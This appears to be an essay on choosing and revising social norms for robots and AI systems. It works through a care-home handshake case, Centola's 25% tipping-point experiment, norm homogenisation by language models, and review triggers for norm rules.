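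Leibo and colleagues would let communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within "broader societal constraints". The developer of the underlying model would still maintain basic safety limits. In an earlier paper, Leibo and colleagues also let individual users make further adjustments. They recommend this approach because they don't expect people to agree on one morality, no matter how much they know or how long they talk. They deny that the approach is relativism. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, in which the patches can have any pattern but the stitching has to be sound. The stitching stands for the courts, negotiations and habits of compromise that stop disagreements from turning violent.

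This reply is weak where an unjust norm causes no conflict, as when one group has waited quietly for its dinner for forty years. Leibo and colleagues themselves include coercion and inertia among the things that keep societies stable. So only the "broader societal constraints" could exclude the dinner rule, and they say little about what those constraints contain.

The simplest filter is to let each person choose how the machine treats her, such as whether it uses her first name. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) explains the main objection, that serving the goals of a machine's operator differs from serving society's goals because the machine also affects other people. The IEEE text gives the example of a user who wants a robot to use derogatory language about certain social groups. Choices can also be less free than they look, for instance if a resident's son is standing next to her when the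 robot asks.

The table applies the four filters to three norms in the home.

| Filter | One ethnic group eats last | Men take off their hats at dinner | The snack queue starts at the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Excluded | Allowed, if men with a religious reason are exempt | Undecided |
| Agreement among those affected | Excluded | Allowed on the same condition | Allowed |
| Local customisation | Excluded only if the wider society's limits forbid it | Allowed | Allowed |
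| Individual choice | Each person eats when he likes, and the kitchen has no order to follow | Each man decides for himself | Doesn't work, because a queue needs one starting point |

Builders can combine these approaches. They can first remove norms that violate anyone's rights, then let each person decide matters that affect only her. If a norm burdens other people, builders need the agreement of those who would bear the burden. Local custom can settle the rest, such as where a queue starts.

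### A handshake and a rule against touch

Suppose the residents' committee holds a tea for new residents and their families. Its chairman, Mr Costa, shakes hands with every guest and is insulted if anyone refuses. One guest, Ms Levy, is an Orthodox Jew who doesn't touch men outside her close family. The robot at the door tells guests what to expect. If the local norm is the only one it has, it will tell Ms Levy to shake Mr Costa's hand.

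The builders should first find out whether Ms Levy follows this rule. The robot can't tell from her name or clothes, since some Orthodox Jews don't follow it, and some rabbis permit returning an offered hand to avoid embarrassing somebody. Many Muslim women shake hands with men and many do not. The robot has to learn the answer from her, so the home can ask on every invitation whether the guest would like to shake hands or prefers another greeting.

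Next they should ask what each norm is for. Mr Costa wants to make people feel welcome and to see his welcome returned. A nod or a hand on the heart can do both, once he knows what it means. Ms Levy's rule forbids the touch itself, so a different kind of touch would still break it. He would have to give up a habit if the greeting changed, but she would have to break a religious obligation if it stayed the same.

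None of the four filters requires her to shake hands. Nobody has a right to a handshake, and she could reasonably reject a rule that required one. But equality between men and women is also at stake, because some people who avoid handshakes avoid them only with the opposite sex. In 2016 a Swiss canton ruled that schools could require pupils to shake their teachers' hands, after two Muslim brothers had refused to shake hands with women. In 2018 Sweden's Labour Court sided with a Muslim woman whose job interview had ended when she put her hand on her heart instead of shaking a man's hand. The court accepted that the employer could demand equal treatment of men and women, but not that it could require a handshake to show it.

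The Swedish ruling suggests a solution for the tea, which is a greeting that Ms Levy can give to everybody in the room. The builders might decide on the following rule:

> Tell guests that people here often shake hands and that a nod or a hand on the heart is just as welcome. Never tell a guest that she has to shake hands. If a guest has asked for another greeting and agreed that the host may know, tell the host before she arrives, without giving a reason.

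Mr Costa also agrees to wait until a guest offers a hand. If he forgets, the robot should not step in, because correcting him in front of everyone would embarrass both him and the guest more than offering his hand would. The last words of the rule protect Ms Levy's privacy, as she may not want a machine to tell the whole room about her religion.

The answer would change if a guest's rule restricted other people. Suppose a visitor asked the robot to keep women away from his end of the table. His religion may matter as much to him as Ms Levy's does to her, but she asks only to control her own body, while he wants to restrict where others can sit. The robot should decline, and the visitor can choose a seat at the edge of the room.

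### How a quarter of a group overturned a convention

A decision about handshakes that is correct today may be wrong in ten years. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how many determined people it takes to change a convention. Earlier estimates, from simulations and observations of women in corporate leadership, ranged from 10% to 40% of a group.

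The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face. The two earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added accomplices who always typed a different name.

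In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25%, it failed, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the last round. In the five groups where it made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others switched. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, and in one pair of groups a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

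A minority can win because people judge from recent experience. Centola and colleagues could predict 80% of the choices by assuming that each person remembered roughly her last 9 to 13 partners and picked the name that would have matched most of them. If 15% of the group is committed to the new name, the chance that most of a person's last twelve partners were committed is about 0.07%. At 25% it is about 1.4%, twenty times as high. Each person who switches makes her own partners more likely to switch, and beyond a certain point the switching sustains itself.

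Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. Their participants had no attachment to the name they gave up, whereas people care about how they greet a guest or mourn a husband. In the researchers' model, a moderate bias towards the old convention raises the threshold only slightly, but they did not test this on people.

### Machines that hold a norm in place or spread one

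Robots with a fixed rule act like the researchers' helpers because they never switch. They can overturn a convention or keep an old one going. When Swedes moved from titles to *du*, machines trained on letters and novels from the 1950s would have kept using titles. Suppose people prefer whichever form matches more than half of their encounters. Without machines, the new form becomes the better choice once half of the people use it. If machines that use only the old form account for 30% of encounters, about 71% of people have to use the new form before it becomes the better choice, because 0.71 × 0.7 is about a half.

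The threshold of a quarter doesn't carry over to groups of machines. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, copies of a language model settled on a shared name, and the researchers had to measure the critical share separately for each model. They also distinguished names the models tended to favour from names they didn't.

Machines may also carry the norms of one culture into others. Models from 2024 and 2025 were better at judging Western values and manners than non-Western ones, and people all over the world ask such models how to word a condolence letter or turn down an invitation. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, some with an AI system suggesting words. The suggestions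 moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles. The experiment was short, so it doesn't show that anybody's norms changed.

Leibo and colleagues describe a related pressure on developers. A model that can't tell whether it is in a library or a casino needs defaults that would offend nobody in the library, so it is bland everywhere. If enough people talk to such a model every day, its caution might come to seem like ordinary good manners.

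### Review dates and triggers

Every rule should have a review date, but some changes have to be made sooner. The thresholds in the table are invented. Builders should choose their own before the robot starts work, because a bad number is easy to explain away afterwards.

| What happens | What the builders do |
|---|---|
| A third of the residents have changed since the last survey | Repeat the survey |
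| One resident in five has opted out of the rule | Ask whether it should apply only to those who opt in |
| Somebody says that the rule demeans or excludes her | Suspend it for her that day and review it for everyone |
| An epidemic, a new law or a religious ruling changes the situation | Review it at once |
| Robots take part in more than a tenth of greetings | Compare with a corridor that has no robot |

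For harmful rules, a single complaint is enough, because a rule may burden only a few people, and others may have given up complaining. The comparison in the last row is meant to detect the robot's own influence. If residents greet each other less than they used to, builders can't tell from watching one corridor whether the norm has changed or the robot's greetings have replaced the residents' own. They could turn off the robot's greeting in one part of the home for two weeks each year and see what people do.

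The IEEE text proposes that machines take part in this work. A machine can compare people's behaviour with what its norms predict and ask for guidance when it becomes too uncertain. It may also suggest a change, but the text recommends consulting users and community representatives before the change takes effect, because systems that adopted new norms without review have caused harm before. The robot in the home could report that eleven people stepped back from its greeting last week, and the residents' committee could decide what to do.

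### Helping people see that a norm has lost support

Machines could also speed up the end of a norm that hardly anybody wants. A machine can ask people in private about a subject they seldom discuss, and report how many hold each view. This might also encourage people who are trying to change a norm. Damon Centola told Scientific American in *The 25% Revolution* that a movement just below the threshold for change sees very little effect and often gives up, because its members can't tell how close they are. A count would show them how many others agree, though not where the threshold lies.

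But publishing figures has risks. In a group of fifteen, a report that twelve people would drop the custom of saying grace before dinner may reveal who the other three are. Residents may also tell the robot what they think the people who run the home want to hear. And a company or manager who controls the machine could invent a majority by publishing false figures, so someone independent should be able to check the count.

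Telling people how many others follow a good norm can also weaken it. In a study of about 290 Californian households, Wesley Schultz and colleagues (2007) told people how much electricity their neighbours used. Those who had been using more than average cut back, but those who had been using less began to use more. The increase disappeared when the message included a smiling face to show approval. If staff in the home often forget to knock, a notice saying that only 60% of them knock could lead those who do to stop. A notice saying that 95 of the 100 residents want them to knock would be safer.
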